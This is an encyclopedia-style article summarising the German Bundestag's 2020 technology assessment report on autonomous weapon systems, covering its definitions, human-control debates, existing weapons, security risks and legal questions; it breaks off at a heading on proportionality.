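# The German Bundestag's Technology Assessment Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems (Grünwald and Kehl, 2020)

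## The report and its definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without a person directing it. In *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl assessed such weapons for the German parliament, the Bundestag, covering the technology, the likely military uses, the risks to international security, the law, the ethics and the options for arms control. They wrote for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German name), which advises parliament on scientific and technological change. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run TAB since 1990 through its institute for technology assessment. But the Bundestag's Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment decides on TAB's work programme, according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020),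 TAB's four-page English summary of the report.

### How the report came about

The committee commissioned the study in 2017. In 2001 it had asked TAB to monitor new technologies and arms control, and TAB had since reported on the military use of space (2003) and on unmanned systems (2011). In its foreword to *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), the parliamentary edition of the study, the committee notes that the 2011 report did not focus specifically on autonomous combat.

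TAB commissioned outside experts for much of the work. In its call for bids, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, it offered up to three contracts, with delivery by 30 October 2017, and wanted the experts to agree on a working definition of autonomous weapons before they began. Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud wrote the study on technology, which mainly underlies chapter 4, the inventory of existing weapons and research trends. Christian Alwardt, Lina-Marieke Hilgert, Götz Neuneck and Johanna Polle, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, wrote on security and arms control, and their study is a basis for chapters 4 to 6 and 9. Bernhard Koch and Bernhard Rinke, of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, provided most of the groundwork for chapter 8, on ethics. Grünwald and Kehl added their own research and take responsibility for the selection of material and the final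 text.

TAB commissioned three studies and included international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict may be fought, in the ethics contract. It budgeted two to three person-months for that contract and about five for technology. The chapter on law is therefore short, and a lawyer soon complained about it.

The report's contents are also older than its cover date. In December 2018 TAB announced in a newsletter article, also titled *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2018), that Grünwald and Kehl would finish the report that month and that it would be published once the committee had accepted the text. It appeared almost two years later, in October 2020, as TAB-Arbeitsbericht Nr. 187 and, on 21 October, as Bundestag paper 19/23672. Grünwald and Kehl used footnotes and text boxes to record some of what had happened in between, such as a round of UN talks in March 2019 and the Pentagon's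 AI strategy of the same year, but they say they had no time to treat all of it in depth. The accounts of weapons and of governments' positions are therefore best read as describing the situation in 2018.

In its foreword, the committee calls the report a sound and valuable basis for parliament's work on the subject. The foreword bears the names of the chairman and of rapporteurs from all six parliamentary groups. On 4 November 2020 the committee held a public discussion, which parliamentary television broadcast live. According to the programme, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentliches Fachgespräch „Autonome Waffensysteme“* (2020), four of the seven invited experts (Altmann, Polle, Alwardt and Koch) had written the studies behind the report, so the discussion was hardly an independent review. Press coverage was modest. TAB's project page, *Autonomous weapon systems*, lists an interview with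 Grünwald on the public radio station Deutschlandfunk and a story by the news agency dpa with a headline about experts warning of a loss of control.

Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, was more critical in her *Statement von Prof. Dr. Silja Vöneky für das Science Media Center Deutschland* (2020). She found the survey of definitions and technology helpful, but she thought that the pages on law were far too brief and that those on liability overstated the chance that anyone would be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes.

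### Four ways of defining an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on what an AWS is, partly because many of them assume that a treaty would later restrict or ban whatever the definition covers. Grünwald and Kehl observe that governments' definitions therefore regularly follow their interests, and that some disputes over wording are proxies for deeper disagreements or serve to slow the talks. They distinguish four approaches to defining AWS, following a 2017 paper by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

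One way to define an autonomous weapon is by its technical features. Arms control has usually worked this way. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export agreement, applies its strictest rules to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. But nobody can yet write such a specification for weapons that do not exist, and technical progress could soon make it obsolete. It also could not separate defensive from offensive weapons if states wanted to allow only defensive ones, because the same system can serve either purpose depending on how an army operates it.

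Defining autonomous weapons by the degree of human control connects directly with humanitarian law and with the widely shared principle that people should make the final decision on using lethal force. But it complicates testing and verification, because an inspector would have to evaluate the person as part of the system, which is much harder than examining a machine.

The functional approach defines an autonomous weapon solely by its ability to perform the "critical functions" by itself: selecting a target (which includes detecting, identifying, tracking and prioritising it) and attacking it. This definition is simple but broad. It would include Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s that searches for air-defence radars and attacks them. It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon, since target selection often relies on scattered ones, such as GPS satellites.

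Finally, negotiators could combine the three in sequence, settling the necessary human role first, then the critical functions, and then the technical questions. Grünwald and Kehl think this could produce a precise and comprehensive definition, provided that defining an AWS is kept separate from deciding which ones to prohibit. They expect that otherwise political motives will take over and agreement will become unlikely.

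Grünwald and Kehl adopt none of the four definitions. Instead, they describe an AWS as a system that carries out missions with weak or no outside human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseeable events in a complex, changing environment. They argue that a plausible description of the relevant features is enough to analyse a weapon's effects on crises or its standing under the laws of war, so they can leave open whether a particular system would meet a strict definition.

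That is reasonable for a broad assessment, but TAB's finding that no AWS yet existed depends heavily on the second half of the description, which concerns unforeseeable events. By the functional definition, autonomous weapons had existed for more than twenty years when the report came out.

Governments define autonomous weapons very differently. France proposed to count only weapons with no communication or control link to the military chain of command, and added that such weapons would be militarily useless. Grünwald and Kehl find it hard to imagine a halfway responsible state that would want one. Germany named the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as an essential attribute of autonomy. The Dutch government started from a much wider definition, drawn up by two of its advisory bodies, that comes close to describing Harpy. It covers weapons that select and engage targets matching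 predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy them knowing that no one can stop the attack once it is under way.

Vöneky does not accept that the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons is an argument against banning them. She points out that states managed to define chemical weapons, biological weapons and weapons that modify the environment, and that they could narrow a ban further, for instance to autonomous weapons that can kill or seriously wound people. In her view, the obstacle is a lack of political consensus. Grünwald and Kehl partly agree, since they also attribute much of the dispute to politics. The comparison with chemical weapons has limits, though. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent, but autonomy depends largely on software, so the same drone may be autonomous one day and remotely controlled the next.

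### The landmine and the Harpy

The word "autonomous" can mislead when applied to weapons. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy was the capacity of free and rational beings to give themselves moral laws, which makes them responsible for what they do. No weapon is autonomous in this sense, and Grünwald and Kehl consider it speculative whether one ever will be. They also caution that "decide", "learn" and "intelligence", words normally used about people, can suggest human qualities in a machine.

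In engineering, autonomy can mean that a system does a task without outside intervention. Hardly anyone wants to use the word that loosely, because it would then apply to a landmine, which follows a single rule (if the weight on it exceeds a set number of kilograms, it explodes) and involves no human at the moment of the attack.

Harpy is harder to classify. After launch, it flies over a given area, searches for radar signals that match stored signatures, locates the source, dives at it and destroys it with its warhead. No person selects the individual radar, so on the functional view Harpy is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. But it has little onboard computing power and follows a fairly rigid program, so many specialists prefer to call it "automated" and reserve "automatic" for mines.

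Grünwald and Kehl treat automatic, automated and autonomous as ranges on a continuum of increasing complexity. They report two attempts to mark a boundary on it. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, suggested in 2013 that automatic systems work in structured and predictable environments, while autonomous ones can also work in open and changing ones. The British defence ministry based its distinction on how predictable a system's behaviour is. People can predict each action of an automated system, but only the overall pattern of an autonomous system's actions. Harpy doesn't fit neatly into either scheme because its rule is fixed and known in advance, but the radar it will hit depends on what the enemy switches on.

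Others have tried to measure degrees of autonomy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology devised a scale from 0 (remote control) to 10 (full intelligent autonomy), which combines scores for the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the interaction between human and robot. A German project called MARA computes a score from 15 variables. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged such scales of little help and sometimes counterproductive, because they focus attention on the machine rather than on how people and machines work together.

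### The US directive of 2012

The Pentagon put forward the first official definition in a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it (Sauer, 2021, *Mensch Maschine Interaktion*). The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, but the following paragraphs cover the 2012 text, which Grünwald and Kehl discuss.

That text defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets on its own, as well as alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself on the final approach.

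Grünwald and Kehl find the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons unconvincing for two reasons. First, a semi-autonomous weapon as the Pentagon describes it already has the technology it needs to operate fully autonomously. Second, the directive does not explain the criterion that is supposed to separate the two, which is target selection by a human operator. It does not specify who counts as an operator, and the term might even cover the programmer who chose the data on which the system learned to recognise targets. Altmann and Gubrud concluded that it is hard to find any military robotics or AI project that could be called autonomous but not semi-autonomous.

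The criticism about technical capability is the weaker of the two. The Pentagon was classifying weapons by how people use them, so it is not a flaw that the same hardware can fall into either class. Grünwald and Kehl themselves hold that the human role matters more than the machinery. The vagueness of "selected" is a real problem, however, as Harpy shows. If an officer launches the drone against "the enemy's air-defence radars in this valley", it is semi-autonomous if that counts as selecting a specific target group and autonomous if it doesn't, even though the drone and the mission are the same in both cases.

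### In, on or out of the loop

These difficulties have moved the debate from the properties of weapons to the quality of human control. The usual vocabulary comes from a military model of action as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A human is *in* the loop if they give the order to attack, *on* the loop if they watch and can override the system, and *out of* the loop if they play little or no part. Grünwald and Kehl take these categories from a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, which added that a weapon with a human on the loop is in practice fully autonomous if that person has little real chance to intervene.

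The roboticist Noel Sharkey refined the scheme by separating the choice of target from the decision to attack it. Grünwald and Kehl match his five steps to the three loop categories:

| Step | Who selects the target | Who decides on the attack | Loop category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | In |
| 2 | Weapon suggests, human chooses | Human | In |
| 3 | Weapon | Weapon, but a human must approve | On |
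| 4 | Weapon | Weapon, but a human may be able to override | On |
| 5 | Weapon | Weapon | Out |

The first step has arguably become rare, because computers now process and pre-sort so many of the images on which people base their choices. The important difference is between step 3, where the system can attack only if a person approves, and step 4, where it attacks unless a person objects in time. Both steps count as "on the loop" in the loop vocabulary, although a person who must approve every attack could equally count as "in" it.

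Grünwald and Kehl attribute the loop idea's success to how quickly laypeople grasp it, but they judge it far too coarse to set a minimum standard of control. War involves many nested loops. Commanders set and rank war aims, planners prepare missions and preselect targets, and others choose the munition and work out the details of the strike. People who demand "a human in the loop" often leave open which of these they mean. The phrase also doesn't specify what the human knows, so a person can be in the loop and control nothing. In their most drastic example, a person approves attacks by pressing a button, informed only by a lamp that lights up when the system has given an attack priority.

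A related problem is that the "target" a weapon attacks is an internal representation computed from sensor data. Grünwald and Kehl, drawing on Altmann and Gubrud, compare such representations to the shadows in Plato's cave. If an infrared signature is a 95 per cent match for a certain type of tank, the system treats it in the next step as an enemy tank. An operator who sees only this result cannot tell that the match was uncertain.

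### Meaningful control or appropriate judgment

The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude cases like the man with the lamp. Its 2013 definition sets three minimum conditions for each individual attack:

- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason why the system proposes a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
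- A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Many non-governmental organisations and a number of states have adopted the phrase, though not always with this meaning. The words "individual attack" require control over each attack, which is far stricter than requiring control over the weapon in general, and some who speak of meaningful control do not share this requirement. The Dutch government, for example, considered it sufficient for people to control what it called the wider loop, which includes mission planning, the preselection of targets and the choice of weapon. The actual selection and attack could then run without any possibility of human intervention. A Harpy launch could count as meaningfully controlled on that reading if it was carefully planned. This would be much more doubtful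 under Article 36's reading, since no one knows at launch which radar the drone will strike or what stands next to it.

The US Defense Department rejected "meaningful human control" and asked instead that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two phrases sound alike, especially in German translation. The department argues that no single level of human involvement can be right for all weapons and situations, and that less is sometimes better because an autonomous function can be faster and more precise than a person. The strongest example is automatic defences against incoming rockets and shells, which have only seconds to react. Requiring an informed human decision for every shot would make them useless without protecting anybody.

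Critics reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. Altmann and Gubrud feared that commanders could treat merely activating a weapon as appropriate judgment. An order such as "destroy all enemy vehicles in the area of operations" specifies a group of targets, so it might satisfy the directive with no further human control. Grünwald and Kehl also list unanswered questions about meaningful control, including how anyone could exercise it over a weapon that has no communication link or operates too fast for people to follow, and whether the standard would affect weapons already in service.

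In 2018, governments were far from a common wording for the demand for human control. That year, the chair of the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons drew up a table of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns that could be combined into 192 versions of the demand, from "maintaining substantive human participation" to "preserving minimum indispensable human decision". Three years later, in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) still found fairly broad agreement that people must keep a decisive role in killing by military means, but no clarity about how to put that into practice. They gave this lack of clarity as one reason why the negotiations had stalled.

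## Existing weapons, military advantages and security risks

Grünwald and Kehl found that autonomous weapons in the strict sense, meaning armed unmanned platforms that can cope with a complex battlefield without any human control, did not yet exist. This definition excludes Harpy, which follows a fixed rule. Like most specialists, Grünwald and Kehl also exclude missiles and torpedoes, because these are single-use weapons and not platforms that carry weapons. They call the more advanced missiles and torpedoes forerunners of autonomous weapons. Several weapons could already find and hit a target by themselves, but nobody was known to have a reusable armed vehicle that could do this in confusing surroundings. This finding rests on public information, and a footnote mentions speculation that the US Air Force might secretly have such drones.

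### Combat drones, and why the air came first

Remotely piloted combat drones were the unmanned weapons that had spread. In the early 2000s only the United States had the advanced type, which flies at 10 to 15 km for 24 to 48 hours. It first used one in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. Three states owned such drones in 2008 and 15 in 2015, and Grünwald and Kehl assume at least 30 did when they wrote. Ten of these states had fired weapons from their drones in combat. China alone had reportedly sold armed drones to nine countries, including Egypt, Iraq and Myanmar.

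The growth is real, although the figures are only approximate. The figures for 2008 and 2015 come from New America, a US think tank that does not fully document its sources, and the figure of 30 comes from the Munich Security Conference. A 2017 list by country, also in the report, includes 23 owners, three of which (France, the Netherlands and Spain) flew their drones unarmed.

The numbers are also weak evidence of autonomy, because software on these drones usually handles flight, navigation, some reconnaissance and the return journey if the radio link fails, while a person fires the weapon by remote control. The rapid spread of remotely piloted drones is relevant as a precedent, since autonomous weapons might spread as quickly.

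Autonomy came sooner to aircraft than to ground robots because flying is easier to automate. An aircraft has open space around it and can navigate and keep radio contact fairly easily. A ground robot has to detect obstacles, plan a way around them and cross the terrain. Most military ground robots in service were therefore unarmed and carried loads, scouted or cleared mines with an operator nearby. Russia reportedly sent an armed one, the tracked Uran-9, to Syria, apparently with disappointing results.

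The sea's few obstacles and few civilians make it seem ideal for unmanned weapons, but controlling them remotely is difficult there. An underwater drone may have to work for weeks, hundreds or thousands of nautical miles from base, and nobody can reliably steer it from afar because seawater absorbs radio waves. An armed one would have to be largely autonomous to be of much use. Autonomy was thus most needed at sea, where armed unmanned systems had barely begun to appear. Of the 14.5 billion dollars the Pentagon planned to spend on unmanned systems from 2016 to 2018, about 13.1 billion was for aircraft.

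Stationary guns do not have to navigate. MANTIS, a German air-defence system, protects military camps with radar and 35 mm guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Once armed, it could in principle fire by itself, but the Bundeswehr's rules require a person to control the firing. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun has a light machine gun and cameras that reportedly detect people up to 4 km away. Samsung Techwin developed it for the demilitarised zone, where nobody is allowed, so it needs to do little more than tell people from other objects. Officially, it works only under human supervision, and its numbers and locations are not public. Operating rules appear to be the main reason neither weapon fires by itself.

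### The Brimstone missile

The most instructive forerunner is Brimstone, a British air-launched missile that entered service in 2005 to destroy armoured vehicles at a range of 12 to 24 km. Its user can program it to start searching only when it reaches a defined area, so that it passes safely over friendly troops. Its seeker then scans the ground with millimetre-wave radar and compares the returns with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. The missile rejects objects that don't match, such as cars, buses and buildings, and keeps searching until it finds one that does. The Royal Air Force advertised it in 2003 as a completely autonomous fire-and-forget weapon.

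Radar targeting works if being an armoured vehicle is enough to make something a target. In Afghanistan it often wasn't enough, because radar signatures could hardly distinguish civilians from irregular fighters. Apparently for this reason, the manufacturer MBDA received a contract in 2007 to add a laser mode to the missile. In this mode, an operator has to hold a laser beam on the target and can divert the missile until a few seconds before impact. The operator can combine both modes, for example against moving vehicles, or use the laser alone for objects that radar barely detects.

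The dual-mode missile kept the older autonomous mode, although it is often promoted as a human-in-the-loop weapon. In Libya in 2011, British forces fired a salvo of about 24 at a group of the Gaddafi regime's armoured vehicles and destroyed several. According to the British government's press release, the missiles operated autonomously, using only their radar seekers. People therefore chose the group of vehicles, and the missiles presumably selected the individual targets within it.

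Armies do not always seem to want more autonomy. Britain paid for more human control over Brimstone after the missile's autonomous mode proved unsuitable for the war Britain was fighting. The US Air Force cancelled LOCAAS altogether in the mid-2000s, apparently over doubts about reliability, control and legality. It had begun developing this small missile in 1998 to search an area for about half an hour and recognise targets by their three-dimensional shape. The United States later developed LRASM, an anti-ship missile with a range of about 600 km that is meant to identify moving ships without a working radio link. The Air Force apparently received the first ones in May 2019. Developing LRASM after cancelling LOCAAS is less contradictory than it looks, because ships at sea are easier for an autonomous weapon to handle than fighters in a village.

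Brimstone also concerned the Bundestag directly because, according to press reports in 2016, the German air force planned to buy the dual-mode version for its Eurofighter jets. In 2018 the government refused to give details, citing secrecy.

### The military case for autonomy

The published arguments for autonomous weapons come largely from US strategy papers and think tanks, and they start with the weaknesses of remote control. A remotely piloted drone usually depends on a satellite link. The signal takes time to travel, the bandwidth may be too low for high-resolution live video, and the transmissions can reveal where the drone is. An enemy can also jam the link or send false GPS signals. In 2011 Iran apparently captured a US RQ-170 drone by electronic manipulation.

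An autonomous weapon could process its sensor data on board, maintain radio silence and keep operating if its communication link fails. This would be most useful in areas that an enemy defends heavily. The Defense Science Board called missions in such areas a prime example of what autonomous systems could improve.

Speed is the other main advantage. An autonomous weapon can act without the delays of long-distance signals and human reactions, which matters most in air combat and missile defence. AI systems had already beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights. An aircraft without a pilot can also turn more sharply, because people can withstand only about nine times the force of gravity.

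Supporters add that machines could take over work that is too dangerous for soldiers, such as driving supply convoys past roadside bombs or entering contaminated areas. They could also stay on missions much longer. Scharre calculated that keeping one aircraft over Libya around the clock from a base in Sicily would take five crewed aircraft that can fly for 8 hours, or two uncrewed ones that can fly for 24. For Mali, 8 hours away, four uncrewed aircraft would be enough, while a crewed one would use up all its flying time getting there.

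But the Sicily figures would be the same for a remotely piloted drone. Many of the advantages people claim for autonomous weapons come from their being unmanned. Autonomy itself adds speed, the ability to operate without a communications link, and the ability to use many machines at once.

In October 2016 the US military flew 103 unarmed Perdix micro-drones as a swarm. Nobody can steer that many aircraft individually in real time, so each has to navigate and react by itself while exchanging data with the others. An armed swarm could attack from many sides and overload the defence, and it would lose strength gradually as the enemy shot drones down. Drones bought in such numbers have to be cheap, which limits their range, speed and payload. The Perdix test demonstrated only coordinated flight, and Grünwald and Kehl judged armed swarms to be at a fairly early stage of development.

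Grünwald and Kehl have reservations about most of the claimed military advantages of autonomous weapons. A weapon without a communications link is harder to hack, but nobody can stop it if an enemy manipulates it or it malfunctions. They therefore expect most autonomous weapons to keep some connection. Armed forces also expect systems to carry out orders exactly, but the flexibility that lets a machine respond to surprises makes it harder to predict. The promised savings are also uncertain. An hour's flight by the unmanned RQ-4B Global Hawk costs about 49,000 dollars, compared with about 31,000 for the crewed U-2 spy plane, although crews of unmanned aircraft can do most of their training in simulators.

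### Would there be more wars?

Governments, especially elected ones, have to justify the deaths of their own soldiers. If a government can send machines instead, it may resort to force sooner, and the public may come to accept military operations as a normal tool of policy. Greater physical and psychological distance from the fighting could have the same effects.

Grünwald and Kehl give three arguments against this. First, any technology that protects a country's own soldiers has the same effect, so autonomous weapons would only strengthen an existing trend. Second, faster intervention could sometimes prevent suffering, for instance where warlords terrorise a population. Third, a state that attacks an equally strong opponent with machines must still expect painful retaliation, which should be a strong deterrent among nuclear powers.

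The retaliation argument is the best of these, but it does not apply where the opponent cannot strike back in kind. TAB acknowledges this and cites the drone strikes in Afghanistan and Somalia as examples of one-sided conflict. The argument about the existing trend is weaker because a critic may object to the trend itself.

Autocrats could also use autonomous weapons against their own people, since these weapons would not refuse to act as soldiers sometimes have. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, suggested in 2015 that authoritarian regimes might favour fully automated systems because they do not trust their security forces.

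### Flash wars and nuclear deterrence

If two states in a crisis have stationed armed swarms close to each other, the software on one side could misclassify a signal as an attack and fire. The other side's software could fire back, and fighting that nobody ordered would begin before anyone could intervene. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that automated trading has caused on financial markets. The two sides can hardly test for it beforehand, since neither will give the other its software.

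Unmanned weapons could also make smaller provocations more likely. A state might be more willing to send one than a crewed aircraft into foreign territory, and the other state might be more willing to shoot it down.

Autonomous systems could also calm a crisis. They could collect and analyse information faster, which would give leaders more time to think. Defensive systems could discourage an attack, and a credible threat of massive autonomous retaliation might too. But Grünwald and Kehl warn that if such a retaliatory system malfunctioned, it might launch a catastrophic strike that nobody could stop.

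The stabilising and destabilising effects of autonomous systems come largely from different functions. A reconnaissance drone can give leaders more time to decide without being able to fire on its own, whereas a flash war requires machines that return fire without human approval. A state could therefore get much of the benefit without the risk by automating reconnaissance and leaving decisions to fire to people. This is harder for defences against missiles and swarms, where waiting for a person to decide may mean losing.

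Autonomous weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. Grünwald and Kehl imagine autonomous weapons that find missile silos or nuclear-armed submarines, wait nearby undetected and then destroy them simultaneously on command. Even if no such weapons existed, a well-founded fear that a rival was developing them could be enough to destabilise relations. Russia and China already see missile defences and precise conventional weapons as threats to the nuclear balance, so they would readily fear autonomous weapons too.

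Attacking the submarines in this scenario would be difficult because the attackers would have to receive a command and coordinate underwater, where radio hardly works, as the report's own chapter on existing weapons explains. Silos are easier targets because they do not move, but attacking only the silos would leave the submarines able to retaliate.

Autonomy might protect a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Nuclear-armed underwater drones could hide for months because they have no crew to resupply, and the US government believed that Russia was developing one. Grünwald and Kehl think the risk of accidents and the large number of existing nuclear weapons count against such drones.

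### Arms races and proliferation

An arms race could begin before anyone has an autonomous weapon. If one state has good reason to suspect that a rival is working on one, it will start its own programme, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. Grünwald and Kehl saw the beginnings of such a race between the United States and China, whose unmanned weapons were becoming increasingly automated. China wants to keep US forces out of parts of the western Pacific, the United States wants to keep its access, and autonomous weapons would suit both purposes.

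Grünwald and Kehl offer no real counterargument, although they mention elsewhere that armies are conservative institutions and may struggle to fit autonomous systems into their chains of command. That could slow an arms race, but it is unlikely to prevent one.

Proliferation is a danger because much of the technology is civilian. Companies develop most of the AI for consumers and business, and the components are largely available to anyone, apart from specifically military parts such as warheads and armour. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State already had simple armed drones. However, powerful autonomous weapons would take a lot of money and time to develop, and terrorists can achieve similar effects by much simpler means.

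### Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya published possible evidence against the "not yet" finding. Its report covered fighting a year earlier, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons involved, and said it was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. If soldiers used it that way, they did so before TAB published its own report. But the panel documented no attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and it did not establish that one had killed anyone.

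Even a proven case would not have settled the matter, because one could still object that the Kargu-2 is a munition and not a platform, though that distinction starts to seem like a technicality when the weapon is searching for people to attack.

The war in Ukraine offers better evidence of why armies want autonomy. Both sides jam radio links heavily, and developers have responded by giving small attack drones machine vision. Typically the operator picks a target in the video, the software locks on, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch even if the link fails. A person still selects the target, so the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

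This supports the argument about vulnerable radio links, though with simpler machines than the stealth aircraft and ocean-going submarines in the strategy papers. It also weakens the reassurance that autonomous weapons will be expensive. Powerful ones may be, but some of the relevant functions are now being added to cheap drones. No flash war is known to have happened, but that is weak evidence against the forecast, which concerns machines that return fire without human approval in a crisis that has not yet become a war.

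### German purchases

Grünwald and Kehl wrote that Germany had so far invested little in increasingly automated weapons, though they saw signs of change. In June 2018 the Bundestag approved five Heron TP drones from Israel, for the time being unarmed and only for reconnaissance. The governing parties had promised a separate decision on arming them after a thorough legal and ethical assessment. On 4 November 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee cleared weapons for the Heron TP, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026). Arming the drone ends the restriction to reconnaissance that applied when the report came out, but does not by itself make the drone autonomous.

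Loitering munitions are closer to autonomous weapons. Grünwald and Kehl list Germany among the buyers of Harop, Harpy's successor, which an operator can also control remotely. In 2009 the German government classified the country's Harop-based system as a munition, not a combat drone, noting that the "shooter" could watch the target until shortly before impact and call off the attack.

However, Harop is unlikely to have become a standard weapon. Hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), a trade-press report, says that loitering munitions were still a fairly new category for the Bundeswehr in September 2026, and that it had apparently completed its first "hot strike" test campaign successfully. The Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 per cent of these munitions to hit their targets in combat. If the rate were exactly 25 per cent and each attack were independent of the others, eight munitions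 would be needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. An army that plans with such odds needs many munitions and has a strong incentive to improve their guidance.

Later that month, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported that deliveries were due to start soon and presented the purchase as catching up after the experience of Ukraine. This fits the forecast that states would hurry to match new weapons, although Germany was responding to the heavy use of drones in that war rather than to a rival's autonomous weapon.

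In 2018 the government told parliament that it rejected autonomous weapons and that people must keep control over decisions to use lethal force. Whether the new munitions meet that standard depends less on their hardware than on who selects the target, what that person can see, and whether the attack can be called off if the communications link fails.

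## Whether autonomous weapons could be lawful and ethical

A few scholars disagree with the German government's position and argue that machines could use lethal force more humanely than soldiers do.

### The humanitarian case

The best known of them is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who designed "moral" combat robots, partly for the US Defense Department. Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that soldiers will keep committing crimes in them. He argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger and takes no revenge. It could also have better sensors than human eyes and combine more data faster. And it would not ignore information that contradicts its expectations, a human failing that may explain why the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin concludes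 that if robots obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would be close to a moral duty.

In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued more narrowly, about drones, that a state may have a duty to spare its soldiers unnecessary risks. The German philosopher Vincent C. Müller also strongly supports autonomous weapons. Grünwald and Kehl describe Arkin as practically the only prominent expert in the ethical debate who does so, and mention Müller in a footnote.

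Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against the law and the rules of engagement and can block it. Critics such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow object that the law cannot be reduced to unambiguous rules. Others have proposed that the governor refer hard cases to a person, but recognising a hard case would itself require the judgement that the program may lack.

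The international lawyer Robin Geiß accepts Arkin's premise that a robot has no life to lose, and argues that it therefore almost never has a compelling need to kill anyone. The law might then have to hold robots to a higher standard than soldiers, perhaps even allowing them only non-lethal force.

### Reviewing a new weapon

Any state that wanted an autonomous weapon would first have to check whether the weapon was lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, but prescribes no procedure. In 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross named only nine states that carried out such reviews. They included the United States, which has not ratified the protocol, and Germany, where the defence ministry does the review during procurement and keeps the result secret.

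The reviewer has to consider both the weapon itself and how an army would use it. In *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)* (2018), Hans-Georg Dederer argues that autonomy alone will hardly ever make a weapon illegal in itself. Even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful where there are no civilians. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful therefore depends almost entirely on the rules for attacks, which are essentially the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

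### Distinction

Armed forces may attack only combatants and military objects. They must also spare enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves.

Identifying an object correctly is not enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Software can identify a warship fairly easily, but an experienced sailor might see from the way the hull lies to the wind and current, and from smoke leaving the engine room, that the ship is in distress and no longer fighting. Grünwald and Kehl raise the same problem with a wounded soldier who tries to surrender. A program would be correct to label him "enemy soldier", but shooting him would still be illegal. To hold its fire, the weapon would have to recognise his surrender from his words, gestures and signs of emotion.

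The law also uses finer categories than "soldier" and "civilian". Dederer explains that medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are protected. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, so a programmer would have to decide how much doubt is enough. Brimstone's radar was far from able to make such distinctions in Afghanistan.

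Grünwald and Kehl therefore doubt that software could satisfy the principle of distinction in the foreseeable future unless it had something like human intelligence. Noel Sharkey goes further and says only people could ever satisfy it.

Even recognising a target is harder than a high accuracy figure suggests. The following example is the writer's own, not Grünwald and Kehl's. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are tanks, and a weapon detects 95 per cent of tanks but also mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. On average it will raise 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones (5 per cent of 990). Only about 16 per cent of its alarms will be for tanks, so if it fires at every alarm, about five in six attacks will hit something other than a tank. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Checking each vehicle twice helps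 only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, who Arkin would add also make mistakes. But Grünwald and Kehl find "better than a human" an unclear standard. In dense fog, a weapon that identifies its targets correctly only occasionally may still outperform a soldier, but that doesn't make the attack acceptable. A fairer comparison might be with a person who has the same sensors and software.

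Lawyers also disagree about the standard an autonomous weapon should meet. Vöneky would require a state to prove, through practical tests in many different situations, that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as an average soldier of that state. Modelling or a manufacturer's assurance would not be enough. Dederer compares the weapon with a "normal" combatant, meaning one who behaves as the law expects, not the average soldier in real wars. The crimes of real soldiers, on which Arkin's argument relies, therefore make Vöneky's test easier for a robot to pass but do not lower Dederer's standard.

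### Proportionality and precaution

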